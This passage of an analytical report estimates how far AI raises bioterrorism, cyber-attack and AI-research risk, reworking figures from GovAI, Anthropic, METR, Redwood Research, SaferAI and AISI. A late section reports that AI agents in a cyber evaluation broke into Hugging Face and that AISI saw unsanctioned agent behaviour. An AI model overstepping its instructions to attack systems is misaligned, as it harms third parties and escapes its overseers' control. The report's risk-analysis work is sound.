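| Would get past the practical obstacles | 67% (40% to 100%) | 26% (10% to 70%) | 26% (10% to 70%) |
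| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.3) |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% (10% to 40%) | the same | the same |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | the same | the same |

Some central values differ slightly between Righetti's tables, and these are from his AI scenario. He labels the third row as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but in his calculation he uses it as the share who get through.

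The number of people is the best-supported factor. Righetti starts from American degree statistics, removes people whose skills have faded or who couldn't afford $10,000 to $100,000 of equipment, and scales the result up to a global estimate.

The evidence on laboratory success is much weaker. With the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, Righetti surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Their median answers imply a success rate of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates, but individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also depend heavily on how long attackers persist. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort and 7% after a year. Righetti assumes that half of the remaining attackers drop out each time the length of the effort doubles, so only about 8% of those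 who put in one month would last a year. He based this assumption on terrorist plots and the survey, and checked it against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships.

The practical obstacles include obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. In one database of terrorist plots, 10 of the 48 individuals who tried to obtain a biological weapon succeeded. Righetti estimates that novices in general have about a 20% chance of overcoming these obstacles, then raises the figure for those who succeed in the laboratory because they are probably more competent at the other steps too.

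He estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that known viruses include a suitable one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds most of his reasoning for security reasons, so outsiders can't check it. The surveyed experts split into two camps over the chance that known viruses include a suitable one. He bases his estimate of deaths per epidemic on the record of natural pandemics.

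### The central result and its different versions

In Righetti's main AI scenario, a trial finds that the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI. A second trial finds that AI also helps them write satisfactory attack plans. He then asks how much the yearly risk would rise if developers took no precautions.

The answer depends on which version one reads. The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* says that the author expects the yearly chance of an epidemic to rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 deaths a year or $120 billion. In the full report those percentages belong to the eleven people who reviewed the work, and Righetti's own estimates are higher:

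| Estimate | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Yearly deaths without AI | Yearly deaths with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six subject experts among them | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths equals a loss of about $100 billion at the value per life that American disaster planners use. The reviewers read a draft with his estimates before giving their own, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it looks. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. The subject experts also expected a smaller effect in the AI scenario. They thought it would raise the number of people able to carry out an attack from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

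The death figures are also too low for a statistical reason. Righetti calls them expected deaths, which would make them means, but they are the medians of his simulations. His 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If that range is roughly lognormal, the mean is about four times the median, which gives about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. The increase is then about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. This correction changes the result more than replacing Righetti's estimates with the reviewers' does.

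### Rerunning the calculation with a smaller gain

The ten-point gain is hypothetical. A trial of mid-2025 models by Hong and colleagues used simpler tasks, and its interval for the gain in completing all three core tasks ended at 6.9 points, which excludes a gain of ten. For a single task, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.42, with an upper limit of 2.62.

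The next table puts these ratios into the risk model. Each row multiplies the central values, changing only what it describes, except the last row, which combines all of Righetti's changes.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Science graduates' laboratory success × 1.42 | 0.18% | 1.1 |
| Science graduates' laboratory success × 2.62 | 0.21% | 1.3 |
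| PhDs' laboratory success × 1.42 | 0.21% | 1.3 |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.28% | 1.7 |
| Twice as many people without PhDs try | 0.20% | 1.3 |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises by 10 points | 0.47% | 2.9 |
| All of Righetti's changes | 1.14% | 7.0 |

With the trial's central estimate, the yearly risk rises by about 8%, or about 160 deaths on Righetti's median baseline of 2,000, which is about a seventy-fifth of his headline increase. But adding the trial's upper limit of 6.9 percentage points to the graduates' 1% would more than double the yearly risk. The ratio probably applies to making a virus better than the percentage-point increase does, because the trial's tasks were easier. Both figures describe mid-2025 models, and current ones probably help more.

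The ten-point gain alone accounts for about a third of the rise in Righetti's scenario. He also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of PhDs, raises everyone else's tenfold, and doubles the share of people without PhDs who try. If the last assumption is wrong and AI changes only ability, the yearly chance reaches 0.69% instead of 1.14%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a change in motivation that Righetti argues for but does not measure.

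Another of his choices probably makes his estimate too high. A trial pays people to stay for three months, but on his own assumptions only about a third of attackers who put in one month would last that long. He still adds the full ten points to the whole group's success rate. If only that third benefited, the gain would be about three points, and the yearly chance would rise to 0.26% instead of 0.47%. The true figure could be higher than 0.26%, since AI might also help people succeed sooner, and the most patient might gain more than ten points.

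The PhDs account for a disproportionate share of the risk without AI, about three quarters, because they are more capable and, Righetti assumes, more likely to try. Applying the same ratio of 1.42 to them therefore adds nearly four times as much risk as applying it to science graduates. Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists, so there is no laboratory evidence of uplift for the group that contributes most to the baseline.

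The yearly chance of an epidemic depends more on motivation than on any other parameter. The chance without AI runs from 0.05% to 1.2% across Righetti's range for how many PhDs would try, but only from 0.13% to 0.26% across his range for science graduates' laboratory success, which trials can help to narrow. For deaths, severity matters even more than motivation, because its range spans a factor of 100.

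Motivation also affects how much a given uplift matters. A ten-point gain in ability adds 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk if 0.003 science graduates per million would attempt an attack each year, and 3 points if 0.3 per million would. Both values lie within Righetti's 90% range, so even a perfect laboratory trial would leave the extra risk uncertain by a factor of 100.

### Why attacks are rare

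Biological attacks almost never happen. Two common explanations are that they are difficult and that biological weapons are bad weapons. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports hearing the second from people with decades of laboratory experience. An attacker can't aim a virus or decide when it will spread, and can't protect their own side without a vaccination campaign that would give the plan away. For almost any purpose, a bomb, gun, chemical weapon or cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable.

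The two explanations lead to very different forecasts about AI. Suppose that science graduates' success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of Righetti's figure, but that ten times as many would try. The number of successful attacks without AI stays the same, so the historical record fits both versions. But if AI raises the success rate by ten percentage points, the yearly risk now rises by 3.1 percentage points instead of 0.31. AI could therefore add much more risk if difficulty has been holding back many willing attackers than if few people want such a weapon.

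The historical record also provides little evidence about the overall rate. Righetti's central estimate is a 1% chance per year of an attack by someone able to carry it out, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. The chance of thirty years without an attack would be 74% at the central estimate, 97% at the bottom of the range and about 8% at the top.

Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with other rare crimes. Case studies suggest that about two science graduates in thirty years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, or 0.01 per million per year. Americans attempt to assassinate a president at a rate of nearly 0.1 per million. The surveyed experts and forecasters gave much higher rates for PhDs, between 1 and 100 per million. Righetti treats these as an upper bound because some of them seemed unreasonable to him.

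He is clearly right to dismiss the top of that range. If 100 per million of the roughly 20,000 capable PhDs tried each year, there would be two attacks a year and an epidemic every two or three years. The bottom is harder to dismiss, because one per million would mean an attack about every fifty years, which fits the record. That rate would nearly triple the estimated risk without AI.

Public records also omit attempts that failed early or that the police did not disclose. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some specialists told him they believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Intending to use ricin is very different from trying to start an epidemic, but the example shows that a rate based on public cases can be too low by a factor of thirty.

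### Does AI change how many people try?

Righetti doubles the number of attempts because people are more willing to start a project when they think it might work. Someone who expects to spend a year on a 1% chance of success will probably do something else, but may reconsider if the project takes three months and has a 20% chance. Ability and motivation also reinforce each other. In his simulations, raising science graduates' success rate to 10% leaves yearly deaths below 10,000, and raising their motivation to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises them above 100,000.

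Olvera points out that AI also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier. If it helps with every kind of attack, it may not make biological weapons more attractive than the alternatives. She thinks this could change if laboratories become automated or economic upheaval embitters large numbers of people. Publicity alone may also do less than feared to interest attackers in biological weapons. Righetti cites research suggesting that even COVID-19 did not make them more prominent in the thinking of Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

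Her argument applies best to attackers with a political goal, who choose among weapons by what they achieve. It applies less well to the few who want to kill as many people as possible, who are the subject of Righetti's scenario. For them, the alternative to a virus is no attack on that scale. Assuming no change in motivation therefore tends to be too low for this group, while assuming a doubling among all science graduates could be too high or too low.

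AI companies can see some attempts directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. In its cyber cases, individuals ran campaigns that, according to Anthropic, would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. So at least some criminals adopt AI quickly when it works. But nobody can calculate a rate of attempts from these cases, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and they come from only one company's services. A yearly count of serious attempts, together with the number of users, would be more useful for a risk model, though it would miss everyone who used another company's model or escaped detection.

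### Obstacles that advice does not remove

Two specialists whom Olvera consulted estimated how many Americans could misuse a virus's genetic code. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 academics, or up to three times as many people if the private sector is included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, put it at 40 to 70. Righetti's figure of 22,000 capable PhDs worldwide implies about 6,000 in the United States, close to Sharkey's lower number.

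Montague's and Sharkey's reasoning shows how much of the barrier is knowledge. Montague starts with 400,000 to 700,000 people and makes three cuts. He estimates that one person in ten knows how to do the hardest step, one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough, which leaves 40 to 70 people. An AI model that supplied all the missing knowledge would remove only the first cut and raise the count to between 400 and 700. Sharkey thinks that about a third of the 20,000 to 30,000 people with the skills and equipment would work out the method on their own, so by his estimate perfect advice would at most triple the number.

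These ceilings apply to trained people who use their employer's laboratory. Righetti's attackers buy their own equipment, so they don't need to hide from colleagues. The number of novices a model might teach is also much larger. Which scenario is more realistic depends on whether a home laboratory would work, which experts also disagree about.

Righetti's AI scenario includes no separate increase for help with planning. Without AI, only unusually able novices get through the laboratory work, and they also tend to be good at everything else. With AI, people of more ordinary ability also get through, and they are worse at avoiding mistakes. Righetti assumes that better planning advice roughly makes up for this, so he leaves the share who overcome the practical obstacles at 26%. If AI helped in the laboratory but not with planning, the share among these additional people might be nearer the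 20% he estimates for novices in general. The yearly chance in the AI scenario would then be about 0.93% instead of 1.14%.

The last two factors, the chance of an epidemic and its severity, also stay fixed in the main scenario, because Righetti assumes that the attacker copies a known virus. In another scenario, AI or other tools help attackers find a more dangerous one. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but yearly deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. An analyst who wrongly assumes that AI doesn't help with virus discovery could therefore greatly underestimate deaths.

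Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend separate estimates for different kinds of attacker. Organised groups can share skills and equipment, so they are more likely than lone attackers to act on better information. Insiders can get around checks on access, which makes safeguards on the AI model less useful. States, like the skilled attacker in the first section, may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute terms. Righetti leaves out groups, insiders and states, and says his estimate may be better seen as a lower bound on total biological risk.

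### What the attacker would have used instead

An uplift estimate also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose that 1% of science graduates could make the virus with only the internet, 3% with a free open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and 4% with a new model. In Righetti's risk model, the new model adds 0.09 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic compared with the internet alone, and 0.03 points compared with the free model. The first figure is the effect of AI so far, and the second is the effect of releasing this particular model.

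The human trials described earlier, which covered planning, written biology questions and laboratory work, all used the internet as the baseline. They therefore measure the effect of AI in general, not the marginal risk of a single release. An older model from the same company is a useful baseline for tracking progress, but it is the right baseline for marginal risk only if attackers can still use it and have nothing better.

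The realistic baseline for a release decision is the best tool the attacker could otherwise get, judged by its safeguards as well as its test scores. A free model that scores slightly lower but answers every question may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model behind good filters. In that case, the stronger model adds little as long as its filters work.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explicitly assesses the marginal risk of Beam, an open-weight model. The company rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The company tested Beam alongside twelve other models. On 200 questions about molecular biology, Beam came eighth with 48.5%, while Kimi K3 came first with 59.3%.

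On this test, someone who can already use Kimi K3 has little reason to switch to Beam. But all thirteen models scored above 43%, and SecureBio reports that 33% is better than the median expert on questions matched to their field. Beam therefore looks strong compared with experts, though unremarkable among models. Reflection AI also notes that the test doesn't measure whether a model improves a user's laboratory work.

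Comparing models' scores also leaves out differences in what they cost to run. Reflection AI says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. A model that provides no more knowledge than others can still add risk if it is cheap enough for people who couldn't afford to run them.

### How small increases add up

As the first section noted, comparing each release only with the last can hide a large total increase. If every new AI model raised science graduates' laboratory success rate by a tenth, starting from 1%, the first release would add 0.1 percentage points to that rate and, in Righetti's risk model, raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by only about 2%. Most developers would probably call that increase immaterial, and the next one too. After 25 releases, the success rate would be nearly 11 times its starting value (1.1^25), and the yearly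 chance of an epidemic would have almost tripled, from 0.16% to 0.47%, although no single release had made a large difference.

A strict rule against releasing any model more capable than the best one already available would stop total risk from rising through greater capability. But a rule against "material" increases allows small ones, and each becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Either rule fails if one developer ignores it, because everyone else can then catch up and truthfully report no marginal risk.

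The marginal risks of several equally capable models can also sum to less than the risk the models add together. Suppose two free models would each raise the graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%. If either were withdrawn, the graduates could use the other, so each model has a marginal risk of zero, even though together they add ten percentage points. Both developers could correctly say that their own model makes no difference, but an official who added up their assessments would wrongly conclude that AI had added no risk.

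A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably use the marginal figure, since holding back wouldn't remove its competitors' models. A government can set rules for all companies, so it also needs to know how much AI helps attackers in total, compared with a world without it. Developers could inform both companies and governments by reporting two numbers for each model: how much it helps compared with the internet alone, and how much it helps compared with the best free alternative on a stated date. If the first number kept rising from release to release while the second stayed near zero, the risk would be growing across the industry even though no single release appeared to cause it.

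## Estimates for cyber attacks and AI research

Data is scarce for biological estimates but more plentiful for cyber attacks and AI research, because testers can point a model at an imitation network without hurting anyone, and AI companies can watch their own engineers at work. But most of this data concerns single tasks, such as writing a piece of code or finding a flaw in a program, while risk depends on how much damage attackers do or how fast AI systems improve. An analyst who assumes that a gain on one task produces an equal gain in the final outcome will usually overstate the uplift, because the steps that the model doesn't speed up take as long as before.

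Computer engineers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the speed of the whole job is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes up 60% of the time in a research project, and waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take up the other 40%. If a model makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes 15% of the project's original time. The whole project then takes 55% of its original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

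### Anthropic's fourfold gain

AI companies count faster AI research as a risk because models that help build better models could start a feedback loop. Anthropic explains its threshold for this risk in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace.

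Anthropic's technical staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive as they would be without any AI. The company still estimated that this gain less than doubles the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test promising ideas at scale and extra effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed.

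One measurement seemed to conflict with this. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single index, and its models' scores had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them much. It calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.

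Anthropic also argued that any AI help behind the faster trend must have come from earlier models, so the trend is weak evidence about Mythos Preview itself. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this reasoning is backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

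In the first weeks of use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These checks could only lower the estimate, because Anthropic checked only claimed successes, not contributions that nobody had noticed.

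Anthropic's main reason for its conclusion was that its staff had used Mythos Preview heavily in daily work, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

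### Did the staff really become four times as productive?

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

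| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| What the developers expected beforehand | 24% less |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less |
| What the trial measured | 19% more |

An analyst who relied on the developers' own estimates would have reported a gain where there was a loss.

Those results are for tools from early 2025. In August of that year, METR (2026) began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks both figures probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.

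So the developers' own estimates overstated the effect of AI, and METR's second trial probably understated it. A fourfold speed-up would cut the time per task by 75%, which is far outside both of METR's intervals. Part of the gap may be because Mythos Preview is stronger than any model the developers used and Anthropic's staff are probably keener users.

Part of it may also come from what the question measured. METR (2026) describes Anthropic's figure as the result of a Slack poll of 130 people. METR itself surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, even though the project hardly needed one. If Anthropic's staff were thinking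 of speed, and the same proportion holds for them, their fourfold gain would make their work 1.9 to 2.7 times as valuable.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

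### How much progress does faster work buy?

Redwood Research's post defines the gain more strictly, as the factor by which all of a company's staff would have to speed up, in everything they do, to make up for losing AI. Call this factor L. The author's estimate of how it affects the pace of AI progress is roughly

pace of progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below 1 because computing power for experiments doesn't grow along with the staff's speed. The last third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The author considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they change the answer a great deal:

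| Exponent | Pace of progress if L is 4 | L needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

In the bottom row, a true fourfold gain would already have put Mythos Preview over Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic claims that a doubling would need about a fortyfold gain, which is more reassuring than any of the three rows, but its system card doesn't give the exponent it used. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the calculation behind this claim or show it to outside reviewers.

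The author also doubts that L is close to 4. His best guess is 1.55, which gives about 18% faster progress under the formula. Anthropic could therefore be right that the model was below the threshold even if its conversion is wrong. But the margin would then depend on the staff having overstated their gain, and a future model could reach the threshold much sooner than one would expect from the factor of ten.

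The best evidence on how gains shrink along the way comes from ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. With every generation of tools up to autonomous agents, the average changes were:

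| Output | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | up 180% |
| Projects worked on | up 50% |
| Releases | up 30% |

In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps also rose, but total use of them in their first three months did not.

If commits multiply by 2.8 and releases by 1.3, then as a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, the assisted work behaves as if it made up 36% of the effort behind a release. However fast that work became, releases would rise by no more than about 56%.

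Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one makes up for a lack of the other. If two inputs matter equally and one quadruples, output doubles with an elasticity of 1 but rises by only 25% with an elasticity of 0.25. At 0.25, no increase in that input alone could raise output by more than 26%. Redwood Research's formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between staff speed and computing power, which is one reason it gives larger gains than the software data would suggest.

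Nobody knows whether AI research follows the same pattern as software releases. The study is observational, does not cover software that companies use internally, and may not apply to other fields. Its result can also go out of date quickly. A tool that takes over code review would remove the bottleneck, and an analyst who kept using the old conversion would then understate the gain.

Anthropic's later statements do not rule this out. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at automated AI research and that its abilities were on the expected trend. METR's testing was consistent with that judgment. Axios reported that by August, the company was seeing signs that its models' ability to do research by themselves was accelerating.

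### Nine models of cyber risk

Bottlenecks limit a cyber attack too, since every step has to work. But an attacker with better tools can also go after more targets, so total harm can grow even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, include this in nine risk models that they built for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model covers one kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and multiplies four factors:

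expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first used case studies and reports on real attacks to estimate the four factors for attackers without AI. They then showed experts tasks from two cyber benchmarks and asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could do the task. This lets them use a new model's benchmark scores to make a new risk estimate.

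The method takes a lot of expert time. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine specialists each gave 50 estimates. For the other eight kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts instead. On ransomware, the only kind of attack that both estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The specialists' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated one, so the risk models for the other eight kinds of attack may well understate the uplift.

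AI from late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead or hinder very skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the apparent fall comes from a flaw in the method.

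The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI model and that defenders don't adapt, and both assumptions push the results up. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them. Once safeguards improve, they suggest multiplying the results by an attacker's chance of getting access. Other choices push the results down, because the risk models include only one path through each attack, leave out entirely new kinds of attack, and may give too little weight to rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

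Their inputs also went out of date quickly. They set the state of the art at 55% of tasks on Cybench, one of the benchmarks, and separately calculated the risk from a future model that could do all the tasks. By April 2026, about half a year later, Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench challenges on which Anthropic tested it, so the future case already applied to the factors that depend on Cybench.

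### People with models, and models alone

A trial with people found that AI helped much less than benchmark scores might suggest. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, and AI's effect on completion was mostly not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

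On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical training. It helped novices most with the first questions, which suggests that it helped them more with starting the attack than with finishing it. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, so the safeguards in this trial slowed people down but did not stop them.

The trial used mostly 2025 models, and people still did the work. A few months later, a stronger model completed a long simulated attack without a person guiding each step.

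AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that runs from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models up to February 2026, the best single attempt completed 22 steps.

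Real company networks are usually harder to attack than the imitation, which has no defenders, none of the usual defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. According to AISI, the attack also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that nobody can yet say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

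The missing defenders could greatly reduce the success rate. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and ending the attack at each of the 32 steps, the attacker would have a 19% chance (0.95^32) of avoiding being stopped, and the success rate would drop from 30% to about 6%. With a 10% chance at each step, it would drop to about 1%. But an automated attacker can try many networks, and a hundred attempts at a 1% success rate would still produce one success on average.

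Other features of the test understate the danger. AISI found that a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit AISI had set. Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

AISI's next results were higher. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

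A little evidence comes from a defended system. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's research platform, and found real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff knew the platform and nobody was trying to stop them, so this doesn't show that an outsider would succeed. But it suggests that models can still be useful against defended systems, and that defenders can use the models too, which would lower the risk if they found and repaired the weaknesses first.

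### When the worst case turned out to be right

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

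On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the first model the company has placed at that level. If an analyst in August had dismissed Critical as excessive caution and used High as the realistic value, that estimate would have proved too low within 25 days.

The rule-out argument from biology therefore worked differently here. OpenAI treated the higher level as possible and kept testing until a finding resolved the doubt, whereas Anthropic's doubt about CB-1 has lasted for more than a year. Cyber evaluators have an easier job because they can test whether the model finds flaws in real software, with the owner's permission.

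The new rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, not how many attacks will follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later and also described stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

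### What the incidents of 2026 imply

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. In August, AISI disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests, an exercise that covered seven models and 122 runs. According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cyber incidents that month when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from very low to low.

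These cases bear on three assumptions. The first is that every attack begins with a person who wants to do harm. SaferAI's models and the biological ones are based on the number of attackers, so they omit break-ins that nobody intended. Even an analyst who deliberately chose a high number of criminals would have missed the Hugging Face attack. Estimates of cyber risk now need a separate term for attacks by AI agents that exceed their instructions, which would depend on how many agents are running and how well developers contain them.

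Another assumption is that AI raises the number of attempts per attacker only modestly. SaferAI's simulated experts expected this because criminals risk arrest and lack infrastructure. Neither limit applies to hundreds of agents that run on a developer's own computers.

The incidents also change how safeguards enter the estimate. Assuming that a model has none looks very cautious for a public product with filters, but it may be accurate for a test that gets out of control, because evaluators often switch the filters off to see what a model can do. Filters on customers' requests also don't affect an agent that the developer itself has started.

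None of this justifies raising every input. The agents at Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents doing office work would attack anyone. They also had a large company's computing power, so the case doesn't show that a criminal could assemble such a group. It gives no reason to change the estimated damage from an ordinary ransomware attack.

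## Using a revised estimate to decide on deployment and safeguards

Whether an estimate concerns viruses, break-ins or faster AI research, revising it is useful to a decision-maker only if the new figure could change a decision. A safeguard is worth having if it prevents more expected harm than it costs, which for a single developer means

yearly loss from misuse × developer's share of it × part of that share the safeguard prevents > yearly cost

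The web summary of GovAI's bioterrorism model gives a yearly loss of $120 billion. In a hypothetical case, 10% of this loss is due to one developer, and a filter would prevent half of that share. The filter costs $100 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work it blocks.

| Estimated yearly loss | Harm the filter prevents | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
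| $12 billion (a tenfold cut) | $600 million | Yes |
| $1.2 billion (a hundredfold cut) | $60 million | No |

The decision changes only if the first estimate was more than 60 times too high. In the earlier example, combining four cautious factors gave a figure 33 times the mean. This filter would stay in place even if the first estimate were too high by that much.

The filter is still worth having after such large corrections because it is cheap. But developers also have to decide how strict to make it, and each additional layer of protection needs its own comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a stricter setting prevents another 5% of the developer's share and costs a further $300 million a year, mostly in blocked research. It is worth having on the first estimate, when it prevents $600 million of harm, but not after a tenfold cut reduces that to $60 million. A developer who judged the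 filter and the stricter setting as one package would miss this, because together they would still prevent $660 million of harm for $400 million.

The calculation also assumes that attackers give up when the filter blocks them. If half of them switch to another model that helps them just as much, the filter prevents $3 billion in harm, and a thirtyfold correction is enough to reverse the decision.

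Deciding whether to release the model at all is harder. On the first estimate, $6 billion of expected harm a year remains after the basic filter, so the model's benefits to society must exceed that. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. thezvi replies that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about this. It is also much harder for outsiders to check what the world gains from Anthropic staying at the front of the industry than to check what a filter costs.

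### When better evidence is worth paying for

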